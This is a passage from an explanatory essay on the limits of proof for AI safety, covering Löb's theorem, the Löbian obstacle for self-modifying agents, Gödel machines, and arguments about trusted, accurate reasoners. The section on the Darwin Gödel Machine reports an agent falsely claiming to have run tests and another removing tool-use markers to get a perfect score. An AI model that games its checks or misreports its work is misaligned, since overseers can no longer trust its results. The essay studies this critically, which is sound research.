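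This happens even in ordinary software. Suppose a customer orders 300 clips and the machine stores `made` in 8 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 255. After 255 the counter goes back to 0, so the machine never stops, although a proof that treats `made` as an ordinary whole number would show that it does. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, can also introduce faults that the original code didn't have. Beyer and Strejček remark that C and Java "painfully" lack a clear formal definition of what their programs mean, which makes it harder to know exactly what a proof about such a program establishes.

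Engineers can fix errors of this kind by writing their proofs for 8-bit counters and for the translated program. They can't do the same for everything an AI might affect. A model of a robot arm needs a few equations, but a model of how millions of people will respond to a chatbot's advice would have to represent how those people think and behave.

The specification, the exact statement of what the machine should do, can also be wrong. A machine proven to put 32 clips on a tray may take them from another customer's order. Someone could add a condition that forbids this, but there is no proof that the list of conditions is complete, because a complete list would have to match what people want. The same difficulty applies to the judge in the proposal by Melo and colleagues.

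Supporters of proofs can fairly reply that tests also depend on a specification and a model, because a test needs a standard for success and testers have to assume that conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside. A proof at least lists its assumptions, so operators can monitor them and stop the machine if, say, the arm starts slipping. Many useful specifications are also modest, such as "this program never writes to that part of memory", which is an exact statement about a system that people built and understand well.

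This reply is a good argument for proving particular properties of AI systems and of the software and hardware around them. It doesn't support the hope of proving an AI safe in general. Such a proof would need a definition of harm and a model of the world in which the harm might happen.

AI systems can now write very large proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. If AI can do the same for software, proving that a program meets its specification will take less work. AI can also draft specifications, but people still have to decide whether a draft matches what they intend. Mathematicians have an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it would mean for an AI to do no harm. Lean would not catch a mistake in such a statement, because it checks only whether the proof is correct.

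## Whether a machine can trust its successors to keep its goal

A termination proof covers a program whose code stays the same while it runs. A more capable machine might rewrite its own code or build a successor, and its designers might allow this only if the machine first proves that the new version will continue the task. Gödel's second theorem applies more directly to this case than to the earlier ones, because the machine has to prove something about the reliability of its own proofs.

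### Löb's theorem

The German logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955.

> If a formal system F with enough arithmetic proves "if F proves P, then P", then F proves P.

For any statement P in F's language, Gödel's coding turns "F proves P" into a statement of arithmetic. When F is sound, the statement "if F proves P, then P" is true for every P. But by Löb's theorem, F can prove that statement for a given P only if it can also prove P.

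The derivation uses three facts about F:

- Whenever F proves a statement, it also proves that it does so, by checking the proof line by line.
- For every statement P, F proves "if F proves P, then F proves that F proves P".
- F proves that its own theorems obey ordinary logic, so that if F proves both P and "if P, then Q", it also proves Q.

Gödel's method for building sentences also gives us a sentence L that F can prove equivalent to "if F proves L, then P". Now assume that F proves "if F proves P, then P". The following argument uses only steps that F can reproduce:

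1. Suppose F proves L.
2. Then F proves "if F proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L.
3. F also proves that it proves L.
4. Putting these together, F proves P.
5. By our assumption, P follows.

This shows that if F proves L, then P. This statement is equivalent to L, and F can reproduce the argument for it, so F proves L. F therefore also proves that F proves L. Combining this with "if F proves L, then P", F proves P.

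The second incompleteness theorem follows if we let P be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "F does not prove 0 = 1", which means F is consistent. So if F proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

Löb's argument also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, assume counterparts of the three facts above. Logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic can express a sentence like L, the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

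### A builder and its successor

In a 2013 draft paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the *Löbian obstacle*, their name for a difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for machines that modify themselves.

Suppose a paperclip machine, the builder, may act only after proving in the system F that the action is safe, meaning that it won't cause a finished clip to melt. The builder could switch on a much faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses F.

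The builder can't make a list of everything the successor will do and check each item. If it could work out all of the successor's decisions in advance, it would hardly need a successor. Researchers call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) treats it as one part of making sure that machines which improve themselves remain aligned with human interests. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where much of the work on this problem took place.)

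So the builder needs a general argument:

1. The successor performs an action only if F proves that the action is safe.
2. If F proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The builder can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, but Löb's theorem makes the second line a problem. By that theorem, if F proved "if F proves that melting all the clips is safe, then melting all the clips is safe", F would also prove that melting all the clips is safe. The same holds for every other action, so a builder that could prove the second line in general could also prove that every action is safe, and its rule would forbid nothing. If F is sound, the builder can't prove the second line, so it leaves the successor switched off.

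The obstacle arises only for successors that act on their own proofs. The builder could still replace itself with the counting machine, which doesn't prove anything, and use a ranking function to show that that machine will finish.

The builder can also trust a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, set theory proves that all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so a builder that uses set theory can switch on a successor that uses Peano arithmetic. But that successor's own successor must use a still weaker system. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a way to start with a stronger system. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of set theory. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves about whole numbers is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can build one that uses T₆,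 which can build one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀, and this argument can't justify building another.

A machine that started from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ could rewrite itself a million times. But the system's number falls with each rewrite, so it is a ranking function, and the rewriting must stop. Extending the numbering to infinite ordinals helps only a little, because a machine whose system combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can choose any number, however large, at its first rewrite, but the number still falls with each rewrite after that.

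### Putting off the last clip

It might seem that we should just give the machine an axiom stating that its own proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem this would make the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also give an example that shows what could go wrong in practice. In their version the task is to press a button, but it works equally well with a machine that has made 31 clips and has no deadline for the last one:

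```
each morning:
    if you find a proof that waiting today still leads to a 32nd clip:
        wait
    else:
        make the 32nd clip
```

Suppose the machine can rely on the truth of its own proofs. It could then prove that waiting today still leads to a 32nd clip. If it waits, it will have the same code tomorrow, when it will either make the clip or find a proof that waiting still leads to a clip. Since its proofs are true, there will be a clip in both cases. The machine therefore waits. The next day it is in the same position, so it waits again, and it never makes the clip.

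Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. A machine that uses ordinary set theory avoids it because it can't prove that its own proofs are true. It finds no proof that waiting is harmless, so it makes the clip on the first morning. The Löbian obstacle is therefore useful here, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Successors without end

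The paradox concerns a liveness property, the requirement that a 32nd clip eventually exists. Safety properties are easier to pass on. In 2013 Benja Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each system proves that certain theorems of the next one are true. These theorems state that something holds at every step, such as "at no step has a finished clip melted", and a program can check any single step. A machine can use the first system, its successor the second, and so on. This doesn't let the machines rely on each other's proofs that a clip will *eventually* exist, because such statements don't have that form.

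Fallenstein and Soares extended this to goals with rewards spread over time, provided that later rewards count for less and the total is finite. The claim that a plan is at least as good as some default then takes the right form, which is that at every point in time, the reward so far plus the most that could still be earned is at least what the default would earn. The drawback is that the machine must care about delay. If a clip tomorrow is worth 10% less than a clip today, the machine does better by making the clip now than by procrastinating.

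Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found ways to keep the rewriting going. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), their draft contains two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and no agent's power to prove things falls below a fixed level. One of their methods is *parametric polymorphism*, a term from programming for code that works with any type of data. In a simplified form, every machine uses the same system, which has an extra symbol K. K stands for some whole number, but the axioms don't specify which one. The system has a special axiom for each statement about K:

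> If this system proves the statement about K, and K is above 0, then the statement is true of K − 1.

Suppose each machine may act only if it proves that no clip will melt in the next K steps. The builder knows that its successor will act only on such a proof. The special axiom then lets the builder conclude that no clip will melt in the first K − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Adding the builder's own step gives the K steps its rule requires. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor, and so on for ever.

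From outside the system, we can see that the special axioms are true whichever number K stands for. If K is 0, they are trivially true. If all the system's theorems are true when K is 5, then the special axioms are true when K is 6, and the same reasoning applies from each number to the next. So when a machine proves that the clips are safe for K steps, they are safe for any number of steps.

But the machine itself can't draw this conclusion. Applying the special axiom to the statement 0 = 1 shows that if K is above 0, the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the system therefore can't prove that K is above 0. So the machine can prove that the clips are safe for K steps, but it can't prove that this covers even one step.

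### Leaving part of the machine alone

A simpler solution, which *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests, is to let the successor think but not act. The successor could search for proofs and hand them to the builder, which would check each proof and perform the action itself. The builder would not need to trust the successor's proofs in general, because it would have its own proof for every action. Similarly, a machine that rewrites itself could replace its proof searcher any number of times, but not the code that checks the proofs and starts the actions.

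Designers could also write an exception into the builder's rule:

> Perform an action only if F proves that it is safe, or if the action is to hand over to a machine with this same rule.

The builder then needs no proof that its successor is trustworthy. Anyone who accepts that F is sound can prove by induction that no machine in the chain will ever melt a clip, since each machine either performs a safe action or hands over to another machine with the same rule. The machines can't prove this in F, because the proof uses the soundness of F. But their designers can prove it by reasoning outside F, just as mathematicians go outside Peano arithmetic to prove Goodstein's theorem.

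This has two drawbacks. The rule can never change, even if a better one turns up. The guarantee also covers only safety, meaning that no clip is melted. It would still hold if each machine handed over to a successor every morning and no clips were ever made.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to know how a rational agent could approve of its successors by its own standards. According to the post that announced their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, their technical methods avoid the obstacle but only partly solve the puzzles about rational coherence behind it. They also left open how a machine that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

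### Probabilities in place of proofs

Most AI systems use probabilities, which raises the question of whether the obstacle disappears if the machine only has to be confident in its successor. Tarski proved that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own statements. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented an early result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as a "loophole" in that theorem.

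Their system gives every statement a probability, including statements about these probabilities. If a statement's probability lies strictly between 30% and 40%, for example, the system gives a probability of 100% to the claim that it does. But the system can't always identify the exact value with certainty. Take a sentence D that is true exactly when the system gives D a probability below 50%. If D's probability were below 50%, the system would give 100% to the claim that it was, and therefore 100% to D. If D's probability were above 50%, the system would give 0% to the claim that it was below 50%, and therefore 0% to D. Both cases are contradictory, so D's probability must be exactly 50%, but the system can't rule out that it is very slightly less.

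The system avoids contradiction by giving up this last bit of precision. Christiano and his co-authors proved that suitable probabilities exist, but computing them isn't feasible. Fallenstein also found that a machine that trusts itself in this way can still fall into almost the same procrastination paradox as before.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016, is a more practical theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain it in *Understanding Trust* by comparing it with a standard argument for the laws of probability. If your probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. This test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has done more calculation than you can always win. Logical induction requires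 only that no betting strategy can win *easily*. A strategy counts as less easy if it takes longer to describe or needs more computation.

Logical induction lets a system do some kinds of reasoning about itself, but it doesn't yet give a machine grounds to trust its successors. The system's early probabilities can be almost anything, since it hasn't had time to calculate. At any moment it also gives probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all of its current probabilities is far too long to be one of them. This makes it hard for the system to consider what it would do with each set of beliefs it might have.

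Demski and colleagues proved results about machines that maximise expected utility. They built on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If how well it does depends only on its behaviour, and not on how its code produces that behaviour, then for any plan that involves rewriting itself, there is a plan without rewriting that leads to the same behaviour. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer rewriting. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no realistic machine could work out everything in advance, and one that could would have no later decisions to trust.

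Another version chooses one response at a time, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. Two greens earn it $10, two reds earn it $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is less than a one in three chance that it chooses green on the other occasion, red has the higher expected value. An agent that chooses red twice for this reason would do better if it rewrote itself.

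The theorem about this version therefore has to assume that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that a rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice as well as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this is a strong assumption. Under these conditions, the agent has no reason to change how it decides. This result is helpful for keeping a safeguard in place, but it doesn't establish when a machine can safely replace itself with a more capable one.

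The later paper *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and aims instead for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This makes the problem more manageable but leaves open what happens afterwards.

### The Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a machine that changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its goal, and whatever its designers know about the environment. It looks for a new program together with a proof of this claim:

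> Switching to the new program now will achieve more, by the measure of the goal, than continuing with the present code.

As soon as the machine finds such a proof, it runs the new program, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its present code also keeps looking for other rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching is better than waiting for any alternative the machine would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is the best possible in this sense, assuming that the axioms are consistent.

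Some of these proofs might be short. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that begins with a long set-up phase, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest reward. It may be easy to prove that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing. A machine may also be able to prove that switching to a faster version of a subroutine is better, without calculating how much better.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement, however good, that it can't prove to be one. He argues that this shouldn't worry us, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong, since people often improve software by trying changes they can't prove to be improvements.

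Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine also runs into the Löbian obstacle. To justify replacing itself with another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms, it would have to show that the new machine's later decisions will be good, which requires showing that whatever the new machine proves from those axioms is true. It would also have trouble showing that a switch is strictly *better* than carrying on. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything from them, and its unchanged self might happen to "prove" that it should switch to the best possible program. The machine can't rule this out, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. The lever example may be less affected, because a program that only presses a lever makes no further decisions based on proofs.

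### Testing in place of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a machine that rewrites its own code, but doesn't require the machine to prove that each change is an improvement. The researchers consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Even an extra tool may confuse a programming agent. Their system therefore makes a change and then tests whether the new version is better at programming.

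The system starts with a single agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent examines the logs of its past attempts, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

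After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and begun making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. Most of the improvement carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%.

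Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes and improved agents never modified themselves. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest version. Performance fell twice along the line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench. A Gödel machine would not have made the changes that caused those drops unless it could first prove that they would help in the long run.

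The agents could not change the language model, the tests, or the process that chose which agents to modify. They also ran in isolation, under strict time limits. The results are therefore evidence that a machine can improve the code around a fixed model, but they do not show what would happen if the machine could change everything.

A smaller experiment shows how testing can fail to preserve a goal. The original agent sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not, and the researchers wanted the system to fix this. They scored each agent partly by looking for markers that the software inserted whenever the agent really used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, against its instructions. The problem remained, but the test could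 no longer detect it. Another agent partly solved the problem without cheating and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score on programming tests is a poor guide to how well it will improve itself, so their system also judges an agent by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the ideal of the Gödel machine. The system still relies on tests, so it lacks the Gödel machine's proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system that improves itself by a substitute measure can get worse at its real objective, even if it never changes its goals.

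### How much confidence testing can give

Many people think that the Löbian obstacle matters little, because nobody demands such proofs in practice. Companies release new versions of software after testing them, and people hand over work to colleagues without proving that the colleagues reason soundly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that AI has recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. It also argues that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both depend on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the agent's observations and memory are accurate.

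Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But a successor's source code is a mathematical object, and they expect self-improving machines to use logic when they need very high confidence in some property of that code.

The more times a machine will rewrite itself, the more confident it needs to be that each rewrite will preserve its goal. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, independently of the others. The machine then has a 99% chance of still having its original goal after ten rewrites, a 37% chance after 1,000, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance after 10,000. Engineers who release ten versions of a program and review each one can accept 99.9% reliability, but a machine that rewrites itself every minute would reach 10,000 rewrites within a week.

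The chance of keeping the goal can stay high if the risk of losing it shrinks fast enough with each rewrite. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 for the first rewrite and halves with each one after that, the total risk is at most 1 in 500, however many rewrites there are. But testing alone soon can't show that the risk is this low. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, we need about 3,000 tests without a failure. For the 31st rewrite, we would need about 3 trillion.

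Those numbers also hold only if the tests resemble the situations the machine will face later and measure the right thing. The agent that removed the markers would have passed any number of tests of the same kind. Some changes can't be fully tested. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

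A single proof can cover every rewrite, as with the counting machine that adds 1 to the version number on its receipts, but it has to be about the right goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a machine's trust in its successors and people's trust in the AI they build as versions of the same problem, and points out that whoever is delegating may not fully understand their own goals. For a narrow rule such as "never melt a finished clip", designers can keep the proof checker fixed, let the machine rewrite the rest, and have a guarantee that covers any number of rewrites. For the parts of the goal that nobody has stated exactly, they would still have to rely on tests, and it would be sensible to limit how often the machine may rewrite itself before someone checks the result.

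## Why a machine known to be accurate must leave some tasks undone

The Löbian obstacle limits what a machine can prove about reasoning like its own. People outside the machine don't face that obstacle, and may assume that the machine never gives a wrong answer. If they are right, they can do some tasks that the machine can't.

Turing came close to this point in a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed. He imagined a critic who argues that no machine can separate the provable formulas of certain logical systems from the unprovable ones. The critic says a machine built for this job must therefore sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision in the end. Turing thought this comparison unfair, because mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods and we give them another chance.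 We could likewise let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that the theorems imply nothing about how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, his 1938 doctoral thesis accepted without criticism that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove. After the war he changed his mind and held that mathematicians make mistakes, so they don't see such truths infallibly.

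In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a question that a given machine A must fail on. The question is whether a second machine, B, will ever answer yes to anything, where B is related to A in a certain simple way. He didn't spell out the relation, but this one works:

```
B:
    ask A: "Will B ever answer yes?"
    if A answers "no": answer "yes"
    otherwise: stay silent
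```

If A answers no, B answers yes. If A answers yes, B gives no answer. So A must give either a wrong answer or no answer. If we know that A is never wrong, we can infer that B will give no answer, so we can answer the question even though A can't.

Turing used the term "mathematical objection" for the claim that this limit shows a defect found only in machines. He replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. He also noted that a person who outdoes a machine on such a question has scored a "petty triumph" over only that machine, and that another machine may answer the question correctly.

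### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, developed the objection into an argument that the human mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of it in books of 1989 and 1994, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still lists it among the objections to conscious computers. It has four steps:

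1. Whatever a machine can establish about arithmetic, some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine can't establish that sentence either.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore the person is not that machine.

Lucas accepted that a second machine might prove the first one's Gödel sentence. But the second machine would have its own Gödel sentence, and he only had to beat whichever machine someone put forward as a model of his mind. This is a good answer to Turing's remark about petty triumphs if the third step holds.

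The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning doesn't put a person ahead of the machine. It shows only that the system's Gödel sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove that conditional statement too. To get ahead, the person has to know that the machine's system is consistent. Lucas admitted that "there is no absolute proof of this". He argued that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that we might have to assume it and still be inconsistent.

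Charlesworth (2016) calls the assumption of consistency a strong claim of infallibility, because a single contradiction in a formal system makes every statement provable. Mathematicians' record doesn't support such a claim. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody showed that it was wrong for 11 years.

Penrose's 1994 version starts by supposing that some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and it stays sound if I add the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, even though we supposed that it captures everything I can know. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures my reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the premise that I know I am sound leads to a contradiction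 by itself. Löb's theorem supports his objection, because a sound person who met its conditions couldn't prove their own soundness, just as a sound machine couldn't.

Two other replies concede more to Lucas. Paul Benacerraf suggested that we may be machines too complicated for us to write down our own Gödel sentences. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, so people seem to have the same kind of blind spot as machines.

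*Provability of Consistency* (2026) instead argues that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to Hilbert's, using a procedure that takes any derivation and proves that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. The paper grants that the standard consistency statement remains unprovable. To get from "every derivation has such a proof" to "no derivation ends in a contradiction", the machine would have to assume that its proofs are true, so a person who assumes that the machine is consistent still has a premise that the machine lacks.

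### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, make that extra premise explicit. They don't claim that people differ from every possible machine. Their theorem is about machines that people rely on, and it uses three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
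- A group of people *trusts* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* at a task if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted can't have human-level reasoning.

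Their first task is to determine whether a program stops on every input. Suppose that a system A always gives one of three answers: "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". Here is the program that defeats it:

```
goedel_program:
    if A(goedel_program) is "always stops":
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

This is `contrary` again, but with a checker that may abstain. If A answered "always stops", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore doesn't give that answer, so the program reaches its last line and stops. "Doesn't always stop" would then be false too, so A can only answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program stops.

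The short proof assumes that A always answers, and that it always gives the same answer to the same question. Language models often vary their answers, so the full proof uses a program that never runs A. This program takes as input a program P and a *trace*, a step-by-step record of a possible run of A on P. If each step of the trace is one that A could take and the trace ends in "always stops", the program runs P on this same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0.

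If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it runs P only when A could have answered that P always stops. Suppose some trace ended with A giving that answer about this program. Given itself and that trace, the program would have to run itself on the same input and return something different from its own result. It can't, so it would never stop, and A's answer would be false. An accurate A therefore has no chance of answering "always stops" about this program, however it uses randomness.

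The same method works for harm, using a program that does something harmful only if A answers "harmless". The proof then also assumes that A always answers and that running A does no harm.

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the demand for accuracy. They require only that if A has any chance of answering "halts", that chance is within 25 percentage points of the program's true probability of halting. They construct a program that runs A many times on the program's own code to estimate how often A answers "halts". If A gives that answer more than half the time, the program almost certainly loops for ever, and if less than half, it almost certainly halts. If A answered "halts" 30% of the time, for example, the program would halt with a probability of at least 99%, so A would be wrong by at least 69 points. A can meet the requirement only by never answering "halts", although the program then halts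 with a probability of at least 99%.

This requirement is stricter than the usual sense of calibration, because it applies to every program separately. We usually call a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A system could be calibrated in that sense across many programs and still be badly wrong about this one.

### A plan that the planner can't approve

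The second task is planning, where a system must find a sequence of moves from a starting state to a goal or show that none exists. Panigrahy and Sharan turn a program into a planning problem by treating each step of the program as a move and its stopping as the goal. Unlike the problem of the machine with the broken camera, this one involves no chance. They prove that every accurate, trusted planner must abstain on at least one problem that has no solution, even though people who trust the planner can easily prove that no plan exists.

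For completing tasks, the more important case is one in which a plan does exist. Here the proof also requires that the planner always finishes, which a time limit can ensure. Imagine a cabinet with a paperclip inside and a single button, where each press carries out one step of this program:

```
cabinet:
    if planner(cabinet) is "the clip can be released":
        loop for ever
    else:
        release the clip
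```

If the planner answered that the clip can be released, the cabinet would keep it for ever, making the answer wrong. An accurate planner therefore never gives that answer, so enough presses of the button will release the clip. A person who trusts the planner can work this out and start pressing, but the planner must answer "don't know". A paperclip machine that acts only on plans its planner has approved will leave the clip in the cabinet.

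The theorem restricts what the planner may claim, though, not what the machine may try. If the planner answers "don't know" and the machine presses the button anyway, it will get the clip without having made a false claim. Operators could allow such attempts when failure would only waste time, but they would be less willing to when it could injure someone.

The third task is to tell whether a route exists between two points in a finite network described by a short program. An exhaustive search can always settle this, so the limit is on speed. For any size T, there is a network on which an accurate system must answer "don't know" if it stops before about T steps. People who trust the system have a proof that there is no route, and the proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or a trillion. The reasoning resembles that behind Pérez-Acle's defiant programs, but the short proof available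 to people who trust the system is new.

### What trust adds

In all these cases, A can derive the statement "if A is accurate, `goedel_program` stops", just as the person can. The person then adds the premise that A is accurate and concludes that the program stops. If A did the same and answered "always stops", the program would loop for ever and the premise would be false. Lucas is in a similar position with Whiteley's sentence.

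The person's conclusion is only as reliable as the premise that A is accurate. Suppose that A answers one question in a billion wrongly, and that this question is the one. A answers "always stops", the program loops for ever, and the person who trusted A has wrongly concluded that it will stop.

Under these definitions, whether A has human-level reasoning depends on what humans can prove, which depends in turn on whether they trust A. An accurate system could therefore lose its human-level status when its owner began to trust it, even if its code stayed the same.

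A second machine could also solve the instance that A can't, by taking A's accuracy as an axiom. Panigrahy and Sharan note that any such improved system has an instance of its own that it can't solve. The same limit applies to people. One could write a program that consults a mathematician called Alice and loops for ever if she answers "always stops". If Alice never makes mistakes, she has to abstain, but a colleague who trusts her can answer. The solver can be a person or a machine, but it can't be the reasoner whose answer the program reverses. This fits the paper's statement that it does not argue that human reasoning is strictly superior.

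Suppose A searches all the proofs in a sound formal system F, and answers "always stops" only when it finds a proof that a program does. If F could prove that A is accurate, F could also prove that the trace-checking program always stops. A would find this proof and answer "always stops", which would make A inaccurate. So F can't prove that A is accurate, and people who trust A must be relying on something else that F can't prove, such as the soundness of F.

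An assumption of this kind can already include the conclusion we draw from it. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson (2011) explains a trick that works for any machine M that runs for ever. We write a program that lists the usual axioms and, if M ever stops, adds an axiom saying that the whole list, including this axiom, is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a system with such an axiom would be inconsistent. So anyone who assumes that the listed axioms are consistent can deduce that M never stops. The deduction is valid, but it gives us no independent reason to believe its conclusion, because we could know that the list is consistent only if we already knew that M never stops.

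### Whether anyone would meet such a task

Every problem instance in these proofs contains the system that has to solve it, or that system's description, and reverses the system's answer. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that programs that call the system may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose.

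A company might ask an AI to check a script that itself consults the same AI before each delivery. But an ordinary script would follow the AI's advice or ignore it, while the proof needs a script that does the opposite of what the AI advises. Someone could write such a script on purpose, but an accurate system would only answer "don't know", and the company could then ask a different system, which could check the script easily.

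Accurate systems already abstain for more ordinary reasons, as termination provers do with many programs that use linked lists. The theorem gives no estimate of how often such systems will still have to abstain on the programs people write.

The names of the three properties can also mislead. An earlier version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used "safe" for what the later version calls accurate, and "AGI" for human-level reasoning. Both versions caution that the result doesn't rule out having all three properties in looser senses that may be good enough in practice. A system that gives correct instructions for making a poison is accurate in the paper's sense, but few people would call it safe. An inaccurate system may also be safe, such as a paperclip machine that sometimes miscounts its stock. A single unsolved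 instance disqualifies a system from human-level reasoning, a standard that no individual person meets, since each of us fails at many problems that someone else has solved.

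## Undecidability and prediction in practice

A program built to defeat one checker does not show how often that checker would fail on ordinary programs. Turing's theorem would still hold if the best checker failed only once in a trillion cases. To find out how predictable machines are, we have to look at the programs people write and run.

### Undecidable, unpredictable and random

"Undecidable", "unpredictable" and "random" mean different things, though people who argue from Turing's theorem that AI is erratic often use them almost interchangeably. A question is undecidable if no single method gives the right answer in all of its infinitely many cases. An event is unpredictable to a particular forecaster if that forecaster lacks the information or time to work it out. It is random if nothing that happened earlier determined the outcome.

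The paperclip machine that reads programs from cards involves no chance, but no checker can tell for every card whether the machine will ever make a clip. A factory that only uses the same 40 cards, and has seen each of them run to the end, can still predict the machine perfectly. By contrast, the machine that picks the colour of each clip at random is certain to stop, but its colours are unpredictable. Computer games often use a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that turns a starting number into digits that look random. Anyone who knows the starting number can calculate every digit, while other people have to guess.

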